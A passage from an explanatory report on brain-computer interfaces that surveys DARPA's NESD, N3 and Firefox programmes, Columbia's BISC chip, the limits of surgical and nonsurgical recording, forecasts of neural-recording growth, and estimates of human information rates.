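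How soon the gains from adding channels shrink depends on the task. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Movement Target Direction in Non-Human Primates*, accuracy rose quickly between 5 and about 30 channels, then much more slowly. *Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings* reports no significant drop in how well a decoder identified four people's speech state after up to half the channels were removed. Four people are too few to rule out a modest loss, but identifying speech state is a coarse task that needs few channels.

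Decoding whole sentences is harder, and extra electrodes made a large difference there. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, reran their decoder with different numbers of electrodes and found that each doubling multiplied the word error rate by 0.57. If that trend continued, three more doublings would reduce their error rate from 23.8 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, but they say it remains to be seen whether it will. With the same electrodes, a better language model and test sentences recorded closer in time to the training sentences cut the error rate to 11.8 per cent, about as much as one doubling would.

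### DARPA's million-neuron target

DARPA launched the Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) programme in January 2016. DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) set the goal of an implant no larger than a cubic centimetre that could communicate individually with up to a million neurons. Phillip Alvelda, the programme manager, compared existing BCIs to supercomputers talking over "an old 300-baud modem". The implants then approved for people had about 100 channels.

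Alvelda wanted to reach enough neurons to send detailed sights and sounds to people who had lost a sense. He did not think a million neurons would explain the brain, since that is only one in every 86,000 it contains. DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* (2017) lists the six teams the agency chose.

| Team | Proposed interface | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University | Up to 100,000 wireless "neurograins", each under a millimetre, on or in the cortex | Hearing and speech |
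| Columbia University | One flexible chip lying on the visual cortex | Vision |
| Fondation Voir et Entendre | A camera worn over the eyes, linked to the visual cortex by implanted lights and light-sensitive neurons | Vision |
| John B. Pierce Laboratory | Modified neurons that give off light and respond to it | Vision |
| Paradromics | Large arrays of penetrating wires bonded to chips | Speech |
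| University of California, Berkeley | A holographic microscope to detect and stimulate up to a million neurons | Vision, touch or control of a limb |

DARPA did not publish the individual awards. Science & Enterprise found that Brown, Columbia and Paradromics had each reported between $15.8 million and $19 million, so those three accounted for at least $47 million of the $65 million DARPA expected to spend. Brown University reported the highest figure in *Brown to receive up to $19M to engineer next-generation brain-computer interface* (2017).

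The programme did not produce a million-neuron implant. Brown's team reported in 2021 that it had used 48 neurograins to record from a rat, which showed that the idea worked, but with far fewer than 100,000 neurograins. Paradromics built a research system for recording many channels in animals, then turned to a medical implant. Columbia's chip came closest to the size and channel count that DARPA wanted.

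### Columbia's chip

The chip, called BISC, lies on the surface of the brain without piercing it. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a square of silicon 12 millimetres on each side and less than 50 micrometres thick, thin enough to bend with the brain. It holds a grid of 256 by 256 electrodes, along with amplifiers, a radio and a coil that collects power. A relay unit outside the skin supplies the power and exchanges data with the chip. The paper states a volume of 7.2 cubic millimetres, which matches these dimensions but is more than double the 3 cubic millimetres given in Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025).

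Only 1,024 of the 65,536 electrodes can record at once, because the radio carries 108 million bits per second. The chip sends every ten samples in a packet of 125 bits, or 12.5 bits a sample. At 8,475 samples per second, the arithmetic is:

1,024 × 8,475 × 12.5 ≈ 108 million bits per second

Recording from all 65,536 electrodes at once would produce about 6.9 billion bits per second, 64 times as much as recording from 1,024. Instead of 1,024 channels, users can choose 256 and sample each one four times as often.

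The team first tested the chip in a pig. Two weeks after surgery, they stimulated a nerve in the leg and four places on the snout while the animal was under anaesthetic, and a decoder identified the right site 97.8 per cent of the time. They then held a chip over the motor cortex of a monkey that was reaching for a wand. The decoded speed of its wrist had a correlation of 0.53 with the real speed, and so accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation. That correlation is modest, but it came from a short test with 180 usable channels.

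The longest test, on another monkey's visual cortex, lasted up to 64 days. The monkey saw a striped pattern at a random angle every 50 milliseconds, and the recordings yielded 2.27 bits of information about each angle, or 45 bits per second. That figure measures how much the signal revealed about the pattern. It is not a communication rate, because the monkey was not communicating anything.

BISC's electrodes picked up the combined electrical activity of the many cells near each one, so its 65,536 electrodes also do not amount to 65,536 recorded neurons. Jung's team built the electronics to be fast enough to record spikes, but the experiments did not demonstrate this on a large scale. The close spacing still helped, as a decoder located dots on a screen more accurately with the full density of electrodes than with a quarter of the resolution. But DARPA had asked for a device that communicates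 with neurons individually, and by that measure BISC is much further from a million than its electrode count suggests.

Columbia Engineering quotes Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, as saying BISC delivers "read–write communication with AI". The chip has 16,384 sites that can stimulate the brain, but the paper leaves testing them to future experiments.

The surgery is less damaging than inserting needles, but in the animals surgeons still had to remove a piece of skull about 25 by 23 millimetres. The team hopes to slide later versions through a small slit. In one monkey, surgeons reopened the skull after several months and replaced the chip in under ten minutes, which would be useful for people who might want an upgrade. By December 2025, the researchers had begun brief recordings in people during operations.

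### Damage and scarring

Inserting an electrode into the brain tears tissue and can rupture small blood vessels. Support cells then gather around the electrode and form a scar, which pushes neurons away and weakens the signal. Spikes fade over a fraction of a millimetre, so even a thin scar can stop a channel from detecting them. The brain also shifts inside the skull while a rigid implant fixed to the bone stays still, which causes further damage.

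Thinner and softer electrodes reduce the harm. Urai's team notes that Neuropixels probes, which are widely used in animals, measure 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section and displace much less tissue than older bundles of wires. Placing electrodes on the brain's surface also reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. Five weeks after the operation, the pig's brain showed a mild immune reaction under the BISC chip and a small wound near its edge, probably from the strip surgeons had used to slide it in.

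Some writers use "butcher number" to mean the number of cells an implant damages for each one it records. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, an account of a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, calls current butcher numbers unacceptably high for recording the whole brain. An implant that killed B neurons for each one it recorded could record at most 1/(1 + B) of the brain's neurons. If it killed ten for each one recorded, it could record at most one eleventh of them, or about 9 per cent.

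The same ratio is less alarming for an implant recording from a million neurons, which would kill ten million, or about one in 8,600 of the brain's total. But those losses would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the tissue the implant was meant to read, and a healthy person would be giving up working brain cells for an uncertain benefit.

### Heat and data

Electronics inside the skull must also stay cool. BISC uses up to 64 milliwatts over 144 square millimetres, or 0.44 milliwatts per square millimetre, which is already close to the guideline maximum of 0.5 for neural implants. Engineers who want many more active channels will therefore have to make each one more efficient or spread the heat over a larger area.

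A million channels would strain the radio even more. At BISC's faster sampling rate of 33,900 per second, they would produce about 424 billion bits per second, nearly 4,000 times what its radio can send. An implant could avoid sending most of this data by detecting spikes itself and reporting only whether each neuron had fired in each millisecond. That would still require a billion bits per second, about nine times BISC's capacity, and the extra processing would generate more heat. A cable through the skin could carry more data, but it restricts movement and raises the risk of infection.

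### Keeping the signal for years

Loss of signal is a serious problem for someone who may live with an implant for decades. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, lost some channels within weeks of his 2024 operation, when several of the flexible threads that hold the electrodes pulled back out of his brain. The company changed its decoder and he regained control of his cursor. Other implants have lasted well. The Davis participant used his for almost two years, and Jung's team cites surface electrodes that stayed stable for more than a year. These results don't establish how well an implant given to a healthy 25-year-old would work when that person is 60.

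Software can partly compensate for changes in the electrodes and the tissue around them. In 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Intelligent Neural Interfaces to apply AI to two problems. The first was reliability, or keeping a decoder accurate despite those changes. The second was information content, or extracting more from the neurons that an implant already reaches.

Willett's speech study gives an idea of how much reliability software can recover. The Stanford team normally retrained its decoder every day. When the researchers left out all the training sentences from the test day, the decoder still got about 70 per cent of the words right. Brain activity drifted gradually, so they thought an algorithm could follow it without the user having to stop and recalibrate. However, no algorithm can recover a neuron's signal once it stops reaching the electrode.

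### When a million neurons might arrive

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years.

That forecast has held up well. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) describes recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons as routine. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes recording about 1,000 neurons as nearly routine and finds that progress in the last decade kept essentially the same pace. It also warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied.

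At a constant doubling time of T years, going from N₀ neurons to N takes T × log₂(N/N₀) years. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million takes about ten doublings, because log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. At 7.4 years each, they would take about 74 years. Starting from 2024, the field would reach a million in about 2098, or between 2094 and 2102 with the stated margin of error. NESD was supposed to achieve a similar increase in four years, which would have required a doubling about every five months.

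Other analysts have found faster growth in similar data. The blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech (2021)* reports that Stevenson had shortened his estimate to 6 years, then fits a model in which progress speeds up. Stevenson reran the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, although Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about 7. The table projects growth from 1,000 neurons in 2024 under each estimate.

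| Estimate | Doubling time | Year of a million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 2098 |
| Stevenson's update | 6 years | 2084 |
| Stevenson's later analysis | 4.5–5.6 years | 2069–2080 |
| Accelerating model, frozen at its 2021 pace | 3.6 years | 2060 |
| Accelerating model, still speeding up | Shrinking | 2045 (the post's own forecast) |

The range is wide because the methods weight the data differently. The fits that show faster growth give more weight to the largest recent recordings. This is reasonable if growth is accelerating, but it makes those fits sensitive to a few exceptional experiments. The 2045 forecast also assumes that no physical limit will prevent it.

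The number of neurons recorded at once has grown faster with optical imaging than with electrodes, but Urai's team points out that imaging gives up some speed, clarity or depth. Records set in laboratory animals also usually come long before a device that a surgeon can leave in a person. On the original trend, a million-neuron recording would come about half a century after the date Ray Kurzweil predicted for people to merge with computers.

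Nobody has shown that a person needs a million channels to work well with an AI system, or that a million would be enough. The number came from DARPA's hopes for artificial sight and hearing. Speech decoding already works with a few hundred channels.

### From DARPA grants to companies

Elon Musk was interested in DARPA's research before Neuralink launched in July 2016. Codon reports that he had already met Ted Berger, who was developing the memory prosthesis, and that their scheduled half-hour meeting lasted three hours. Musk's million dollars was meant to pay for human trials and, later, a device to improve memory in healthy adults.

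Neuralink's surgical robot also builds on DARPA-funded work. Researchers at the University of California built a "sewing machine" that inserted flexible electrode threads with a stiff needle, then withdrew the needle and left the threads in place. Two of the researchers, Timothy Hanson and Philip Sabes, joined Neuralink's founding team. The company's current robot, the R1, inserts threads for an implant that sits in the skull.

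In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a trial open to some people with ALS. LINK is the company's first pivotal trial, the late stage meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. More than 30 people had already taken part in earlier studies, although Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, introduces LINK as the first trial of the company's interface. The implant remains investigational, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and the company did not say how many people would join or when the trial would end.

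Neuralink is also testing a speech implant in a trial called VOICE. Myle writes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant produced words in the voice a patient had before falling ill, but the company has yet to publish the data in a journal.

Paradromics took the most direct route from DARPA to patients. It was the only company among NESD's six lead teams, and it used the programme to work towards an implant to restore speech. In November 2025 the FDA approved the company's first long-term trial of such a device. Columbia's engineers have started a company, Kampto Neurotech, which is developing versions of BISC for animal research and raising money for human use.

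These firms are starting with patients, though some hope to sell to healthy people later. Merge Labs is more open about that ambition but further from achieving it, because its founders expect their less invasive approach to take many years.

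## Reaching the brain without surgery

Unlike people with paralysis, healthy commanders and drone crews have little reason to accept brain surgery. DARPA called surgical techniques "not appropriate for able-bodied people" in *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018). Without a nonsurgical interface, a plan to keep healthy people competitive with machines would have almost no users.

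A brain-computer interface (BCI) that avoids surgery must also be small, light, unobtrusive, affordable, quick to learn and able to run all day without recharging, according to *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (2021) by Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). They wrote that no BCI had come close to meeting these requirements.

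### An EEG cap for spotting threats

DARPA had already built one nonsurgical system for healthy soldiers, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A 120-megapixel camera on a tripod filmed a wide area, and software picked out anything that might be a threat. An operator wearing an EEG cap watched the flagged images at about ten a second. Nobody can consciously judge each image at that speed, but one that matters to the viewer triggers the P300, the brain response that DARPA's Biocybernetics programme had studied in the 1970s. The computer kept the images that produced this response and dropped the rest.

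DARPA announced in September 2012 that the software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, and that adding the operator and the cap cut this to five. The combined system recognised 91 per cent of the 2,304 targets that appeared each hour, so it missed about 200 an hour.

On a real night watch, targets would appear far less often than every second and a half. If one real threat appeared each hour and the system still raised five false alarms, only about one alarm in six would be genuine, though that would still be far better than one in 800. The published comparison was between the software alone and the software plus a person, so it does not measure how much of the improvement came from the EEG. An operator pressing a button might have removed many of the same false alarms, though perhaps more slowly.

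The operator's job was to recognise objects, and software has since become much better at that. In 2015 a Microsoft Research program failed to name the right object within five guesses for 4.94 per cent of the photographs in a standard test, ImageNet, compared with an estimated 5.1 per cent for a trained person. Object detectors now find and follow people and vehicles in live video on computers small enough for a drone to carry, and the US military has used such software on drone footage since 2017. The software can still fail on camouflaged or unfamiliar targets. But a soldier who only has to confirm a few doubtful sightings can do so by pressing a button, so the case for an EEG cap is much weaker than it was in 2012.

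### What the skull does to a signal

The human skull is less than a centimetre thick, but it interferes with every kind of signal engineers have tried to send through it.

Electric current from active neurons spreads through the surrounding fluid. Bone conducts poorly, so much of the current runs sideways beneath the skull, and what gets through reaches the scalp over an area centimetres wide. Two groups of neurons a few millimetres apart can therefore produce almost identical signals at the scalp electrodes used in electroencephalography (EEG). Pulkit Grover, an electrical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that he suspected EEG contained much more information than people had thought. Better algorithms may recover some of it, but they cannot recover differences too faint to stand out from the noise.

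Magnetic fields pass through bone almost unchanged, but the brain's field is very weak. It is roughly 100 femtoteslas just outside the head, and the Earth's field is about 500 million times stronger. Scholl's team considers magnetic recording better than EEG in several ways, but too expensive, bulky and sensitive to its surroundings for most BCIs.

**Light.** Near-infrared light can pass through bone, but tissue scatters it. If light travels an average distance ℓ between scattering events, the fraction still unscattered after a distance L is:

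fraction = e^(−L/ℓ)

If ℓ is a tenth of a millimetre, about one part in 22,000 of the light is still unscattered after one millimetre, and about one part in 485 million after two. The cortex lies a centimetre or more below the surface of the scalp, and reflected light has to cross that distance twice. Almost all the returning light has therefore scattered many times and cannot form an ordinary image.

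Scattered light can still carry a measurement. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects the change in colour. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs light differently with and without its oxygen, except near a wavelength of 800 nanometres, where the two forms absorb equally. An fNIRS system measures the change in absorption at one wavelength above this point and one below:

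ΔA = (ε₁Δc₁ + ε₂Δc₂) × path length

Here ΔA is the change in absorption, Δc₁ and Δc₂ are the changes in concentration of the two forms, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how strongly each form absorbs light at that wavelength. Measuring at two wavelengths gives two equations, enough to solve for both changes in concentration.

Detectors further from the light source receive light that has travelled deeper. Physics World describes a blood-flow monitor with seven detectors between 0.6 and 2.6 centimetres from its laser, so that operators can tell changes in the scalp from changes in the brain.

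According to Scholl and colleagues, three-dimensional versions of fNIRS resolve about one cubic centimetre, and the blood response peaks three to five seconds after the neurons become active. Denser equipment has improved the resolution. The system in *Ultra high density imaging arrays in diffuse optical tomography* (2025), with 6.5 millimetres between its elements, had 30 to 50 per cent better spatial resolution than earlier ones and located what people were looking at with 19 to 35 per cent less error. But better optics cannot shorten the delay in the blood response, so the method is poorly suited to a drone pilot.

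**Ultrasound.** Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in soft tissue and roughly twice as fast in bone. A wave that crosses an extra millimetre of bone therefore arrives about a third of a microsecond early. At 1.5 megahertz that is half a cycle, enough to cancel a wave that crossed thinner bone. At 500 kilohertz it is only a sixth of a cycle, but the wavelength is about three millimetres, too long for a submillimetre focus. Engineers can correct for the shape of a person's skull if they have a scan of it, but bone also absorbs more sound at higher frequencies.

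### What N3 asked for

DARPA sought a way around these limits with N3, its programme for nonsurgical interfaces. Notice of the coming call for proposals came out on 23 March 2018, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA eyes new neural interfaces to connect warfighters hands-free* (2018). The agency wanted a portable device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, according to its programme page. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* describes the 50 milliseconds as a round trip, from reading the brain to writing back to it.

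DARPA's claim that this precision would rival implants was generous. Sixteen channels in 16 cubic millimetres is one channel for about every 25,000 neurons in human cortex. A Utah array can pick up individual neurons, so N3's target was closer to the resolution of electrodes laid on the brain's surface. That could still be useful, since researchers have decoded speech using surface electrodes, but those implants had far more than 16 channels. DARPA expected users to combine several devices to reach more of the brain.

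The programme had three phases over four years. Each team had a year to show that it could record from or stimulate brain tissue through the skull. Teams that succeeded would spend 18 months building devices and testing them in living animals. Teams that passed this phase would then test their devices in people. The agency wanted N3 to end with someone using a two-way system for a military task, such as working with drones or defending a computer network.

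Reported budgets differ. MIT Technology Review gave $104 million in 2019, and Codon later gave at least $125 million. DARPA declined to tell IEEE Spectrum the amount, but two teams reported awards of $19.48 million and $18 million. McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *The New Wave of Brain Computer Interface Technology* puts the awards to Battelle and Carnegie Mellon at nearly $20 million each over four years. Six awards would total $104 million at an average of $17.3 million each, or $120 million at $20 million each. The two reported totals could therefore describe the same contracts with different assumptions about their size, or the higher one could include testing and later additions. Both are probably what DARPA planned to spend rather than what it spent, because a team that failed a review would not have received its full award.

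It is also unclear how many teams passed the first review. Battelle announced in December 2020 that it had passed. Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* reports that six organisations received second-phase funding, but DARPA started with six, so the article may describe the original awards.

### Battelle and Rice: adding something to the brain

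Two teams proposed what DARPA called "minutely invasive" systems, which put particles or new genes into the brain without an operation.

Battelle's particles have a core that changes shape in a magnetic field, inside a shell that produces electricity when squeezed. A coil outside the head applies the field, the core strains the shell, and the shell delivers a small current to nearby neurons. The team also hoped to run the process in reverse, so that a neuron's electrical activity would produce a magnetic signal for the headset to read. Reading neurons is harder than stimulating them, because each particle would add a tiny field to one that is already extremely weak.

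Thousands of the particles would fit across a human hair. Researchers inject them into the bloodstream and pull them towards the target with a magnet. Battelle reported precise reading and writing in the first phase. The principal investigator, Patrick Ganzer, said the team's data suggested the particles could enter the brain without surgery.

In 2021 researchers at Indiana University and the University of Miami, two of Battelle's partners, reported injecting particles of this kind into a vein in mice, drawing them into the cortex with a magnet and triggering brain activity with a weak magnetic field. This is good evidence for the writing half of the idea. A healthy soldier would also want to know how long the particles stay in the brain and what they do there over the years, which a short experiment in mice cannot show.

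Battelle was also working with Ian Burkhart, who had regained some control of his hand through a brain implant. In August 2019 he tested a new sleeve with 150 electrodes that moved his arm muscles, and the researchers hoped eventually to run it without the implant. The sleeve was easier to develop than a replacement for the implant, since it only had to reach muscles under the skin.

Rice University's team wanted to alter the neurons themselves. A virus would deliver genes for proteins that make a neuron interact with light differently when it is active, and a headset would detect the difference. Other genes would make neurons respond to magnetic fields. In 2022 Jacob Robinson, who led the team, and his colleagues reported testing the magnetic part in fruit flies. They gave certain neurons a heat-sensitive protein and injected iron oxide particles that warm up in a magnetic field. When they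 switched on the field, the flies spread their wings within a second. That is fast for a magnetic method, but N3's limit for reading and writing together was a twentieth of a second.

Rice had said in early 2021 that human tests might begin as early as 2022. Gene delivery also fits badly with a headset that soldiers take off after a mission, because the altered genes could stay active long after the headset is removed.

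### Carnegie Mellon, PARC and Teledyne: combining fields and waves

Carnegie Mellon planned to record with light and ultrasound together. Sound waves compress tissue slightly, which changes how it bends light, and the right pattern of waves can act as a temporary light guide inside the tissue. To stimulate the brain, Grover's group built on a method from Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Electrodes on the head apply two rapidly alternating currents with slightly different frequencies, for example 2,000 and 2,010 cycles per second. Where they overlap, their sum is:

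cos(2π·2000t) + cos(2π·2010t) = 2 cos(2π·5t) cos(2π·2005t)

The two currents combine into a fast oscillation that swells and fades ten times a second. Neurons respond poorly to the fast oscillation but can follow the slower swelling, so the effect is strongest where the currents overlap deep in the brain. Grover wanted to use hundreds of electrodes to focus the stimulation and steer it from one region to another.

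The team's experiments in August 2019 were at a much earlier stage. Three students stimulated a slice of mouse hippocampus in a dish, with electrodes directly beneath it, and recorded neurons firing milliseconds later. They planned to repeat the test with a material that had the electrical and optical properties of skull. These were baseline measurements for judging the new technique later, so they don't show whether it worked.

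PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, worked only on stimulation. Its device would use ultrasound to shake tissue inside a magnetic field. Tissue contains charged particles, and moving them through the field produces an electric field equal to their speed multiplied by the magnetic field strength. A strong ultrasound wave of one megapascal moves tissue at up to about 0.67 metres per second. In a magnetic field of one tesla, somewhat weaker than a typical hospital scanner's, this produces up to about 0.67 volts per metre. Electric fields of that size can make neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, but they do not usually make a resting neuron fire. The electric field also reverses with every cycle of the sound. PARC therefore had to make the effect stronger or longer-lasting with magnets a person could wear. Krishnan Thyagarajan, who led the project, called DARPA's timeline aggressive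 but "not impossible".

Teledyne Scientific chose magnetic recording, with sensors that shine a laser through a vapour of atoms. A magnetic field changes the atoms' alignment, which changes how much light gets through. Unlike older magnetic sensors, these need no extreme cooling and can sit close to the scalp. A team led from the University of Nottingham had already used such sensors in 2018 to record from people who were moving their heads, but only inside a room shielded from outside magnetic fields. A soldier would need shielding that moved with them. Teledyne planned to stimulate neurons with focused ultrasound, which the skull distorts.

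DARPA's closing page for N3 lists no results for any of the six teams. Of these three, Teledyne had the advantage of a recording method that already worked in people, though not under field conditions.

### APL: watching neurons move

APL looked for a different signal. Brain tissue swells and contracts by tens of nanometres as neurons fire, which slightly changes the distance travelled by light reflected from it. The idea was risky because earlier studies of rapid optical changes in the brain had contradicted each other, and Scholl and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was unclear which biological process caused these changes.

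The laboratory's method, digital holographic imaging, works in five steps:

1. A beam splitter divides laser light in two. One beam illuminates the brain and the other, the reference beam, does not.
2. Light scattered back from the tissue meets the reference beam at a camera.
3. The two beams interfere, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others. The camera records this pattern, which is a hologram.
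4. A computer turns each hologram into an image that gives the brightness and phase of the light at every point. Phase is how far the wave has got through its cycle.
5. The change in phase from one image to the next shows how fast the tissue is moving.

If tissue moves a distance d towards or away from the camera, the reflected light travels 2d less or more. Ignoring the way tissue slows light, the phase changes by:

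Δφ = 4πd / λ

where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, a movement of 30 nanometres changes the phase by about 0.29 radians, or 16 degrees out of 360. A good sensor can measure that easily. The hard part is that heartbeats and breathing also move the brain, and by far more.

The laboratory began with rodents. Blodgett, Bar-Kochba and colleagues (2018), in *Brain imaging for neural tissue health assessment*, recorded tissue movement in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The following year David Blodgett, who led APL's N3 team, told MIT Technology Review that his method picked up neurons firing ten milliseconds after a mouse flicked a whisker. After further tests, the team published evidence in *Scientific Reports* that tissue deformation tracks neural activity. In Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*,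 Blodgett divides the problem into finding a usable signal in the brain, which this work addressed, and recording it through a person's scalp and skull.

*Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface* (RoaFiore, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the signal behaved in an independent experiment with the same equipment. The researchers stimulated the vagus nerve in 17 anaesthetised rats and imaged the cortex through a five-millimetre hole in the skull. The tissue moved about five milliseconds after each pulse, and stronger pulses produced larger movements. In some animals, the team also placed an electrode on the membrane covering the brain to check that an electrical response accompanied the optical one. Eight of the rats received a drug that paralysed their muscles, and the researchers paused the ventilator for up to ten seconds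 during recordings. Responses still appeared, so muscle twitches are unlikely to explain them.

These controls are sensible and make it fairly convincing that the system detects brain activity, but that does not make it a BCI. For each measurement, the researchers averaged the response to 50 pulses over a spot 0.4 millimetres wide, and they discarded responses no larger than the background activity. Averaging 50 repeats reduces random noise about sevenfold. A pilot's intention to turn left happens once, at a moment the computer doesn't know in advance, so a BCI would have to detect it without averaging repeats.

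### From one optical channel to Firefox

DARPA now reports that the optical method works through the human head. According to *Firefox Proposers Day*, a notice for potential bidders on the agency's next optical programme, recent DARPA-funded work measured "a small population of neurons firing in the human cortex" from a fibre on the scalp. The notice does not name APL, but the work used the same principle and 1,310-nanometre wavelength as the rat experiments, and Pedro Irazoqui, who worked on the rat study, manages Firefox.

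This is the most important result from the line of research that N3 supported, and also one of the least documented. DARPA's notice gives no number of participants, no error rate and no comparison with an electrode. Other signals, such as blood flow in the scalp directly under the fibre, could distort such a system's readings. Laser light returning from living tissue flickers at a rate proportional to blood flow. IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Researchers Achieve 20x Signal Boost in Cerebral Blood Flow Monitoring* (2026) describes a brain monitor that relies on this effect.

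Firefox's light source has a short coherence length, which means that returning light interferes with the reference beam only if both have travelled almost exactly the same distance. By adjusting the reference path, engineers can pick out light that has travelled far enough to reach the cortex and reject most of what bounced off the scalp. This is only a partial solution because light can cover the same distance by many routes, so the filter is better at excluding shallow light than at showing which spot in the cortex the rest came from.

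The present system has a single channel, and DARPA says its data quickly overwhelm ordinary digital computers. In the rat experiments, for example, the camera produced 64-by-64-point images 4,000 times a second, or about 16 million values a second for a patch of brain four millimetres across, and the computer had to reconstruct every image from a hologram.

Firefox divides the work between two groups of teams. One will steer the beam so that a single instrument can scan many places in the brain. The other will process the light with analogue hardware, perhaps optical, before it becomes digital data. The programme would have three one-year phases. DARPA does not expect these teams to test anything on animals or people, and experience in neuroscience is optional. A separate government partner will test the parts and combine them.

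DARPA has already changed how it describes the goal. In the original notice, it set the proposers' day for 1 September 2026 and, according to HigherGov (2026), aimed to prepare the way for a BCI with 100 channels, a spatial resolution of 50 micrometres and a time resolution of 100 microseconds. The Sociable's *DARPA 'Firefox' to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) quotes the same targets. The amended notice moved the meeting to 21 September and replaced the figures with the phrases "high-channel" and "single-neuron spatiotemporal resolution".

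The new wording is vaguer and, if anything, more ambitious. A cube of human cortex 50 micrometres on each side contains about three neurons, so the original target was slightly too coarse to distinguish individual neurons. Blodgett was more cautious when N3 began, telling Johns Hopkins APL that noninvasive techniques "may never achieve single neuron detection" but that they could compensate by covering the whole brain.

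When DARPA published the amended notice, it had not yet asked for proposals, and no team had won an award to build any of the technology. The entry DARPA (2026) published on 25 August concerns only the meeting.

### How N3 compares with an implant

The table compares the optical results with N3's target and with implanted electrodes. The times are not directly comparable, because N3's 50 milliseconds covers a whole cycle of reading and writing, while Firefox's 100 microseconds is only the time resolution of its recordings.

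| System | Tissue per channel | Timing | Channels | Skull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | One or a few neurons | Individual spikes, about 1 millisecond | 256 in the Davis speech trial | Surgeons open it |
| Blood-flow imaging with light | About 1 cubic centimetre | Signal peaks after 3–5 seconds | Varies | Intact |
| N3 target | 1 cubic millimetre | 50 milliseconds, both directions | 16 | Intact |
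| RoaFiore and colleagues, rats | A spot 0.4 millimetres wide | Response after 5 milliseconds, averaged over 50 pulses | One spot analysed | Surgeons open it |
| DARPA's optical recording in people | "A small population of neurons" | Not stated | 1 | Intact |
| Firefox, original target | 50 micrometres across | 100 microseconds | 100 | Intact |

N3 did not match implanted electrodes. The optical method came closest, and its resolution in rats was finer than N3 required, but only with the skull open. DARPA reports one channel through an intact human skull, compared with the 16 it had wanted. APL had planned for people to control a prosthetic limb, then a swarm of drones, and finally to take part in a cyber defence exercise, but DARPA doesn't mention any of these demonstrations on its closing page.

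Writing information to the brain is further behind than reading from it. N3 was supposed to do both, but Firefox only records, so like the read-only device Sam Altman described, it would not speed up what the user takes in. Battelle's partners and Rice got their writing results in mice and flies, and both depended on putting something into the brain.

N3 looks better as a research programme. In four years it turned a disputed optical effect into a signal that a second group could use, and it may have led to the first recording of its kind through a human scalp. DARPA could test that recording on epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in place. A fibre on the scalp above those electrodes would show whether the light and the voltage change together, and how often the optical system registers activity that the electrodes do not.

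## How fast a person can send and take in information

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. They think people do not have far more to tell a machine than their hands and voices can carry. Better sensors and more channels raise interface capacity, but Musk's argument also depends on people having that extra information to send.

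### Counting the bits in behaviour

An information rate measures how much a person's choices narrow down what could have happened. If the possible actions in the next second have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about them, called entropy, is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A person choosing among N equally likely actions conveys log₂ N bits with each action. Only differences that matter to the task count, so a typist who hits the right key slightly harder, or blinks between two letters, conveys no extra information.

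Zheng and Meister's main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27 = 4.8 bits, and the typist would convey about 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

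Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

Slow fingers could explain these numbers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds of a 12.78-second record looking at the cube. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning, but looking should be much quicker if hands were the main limit.

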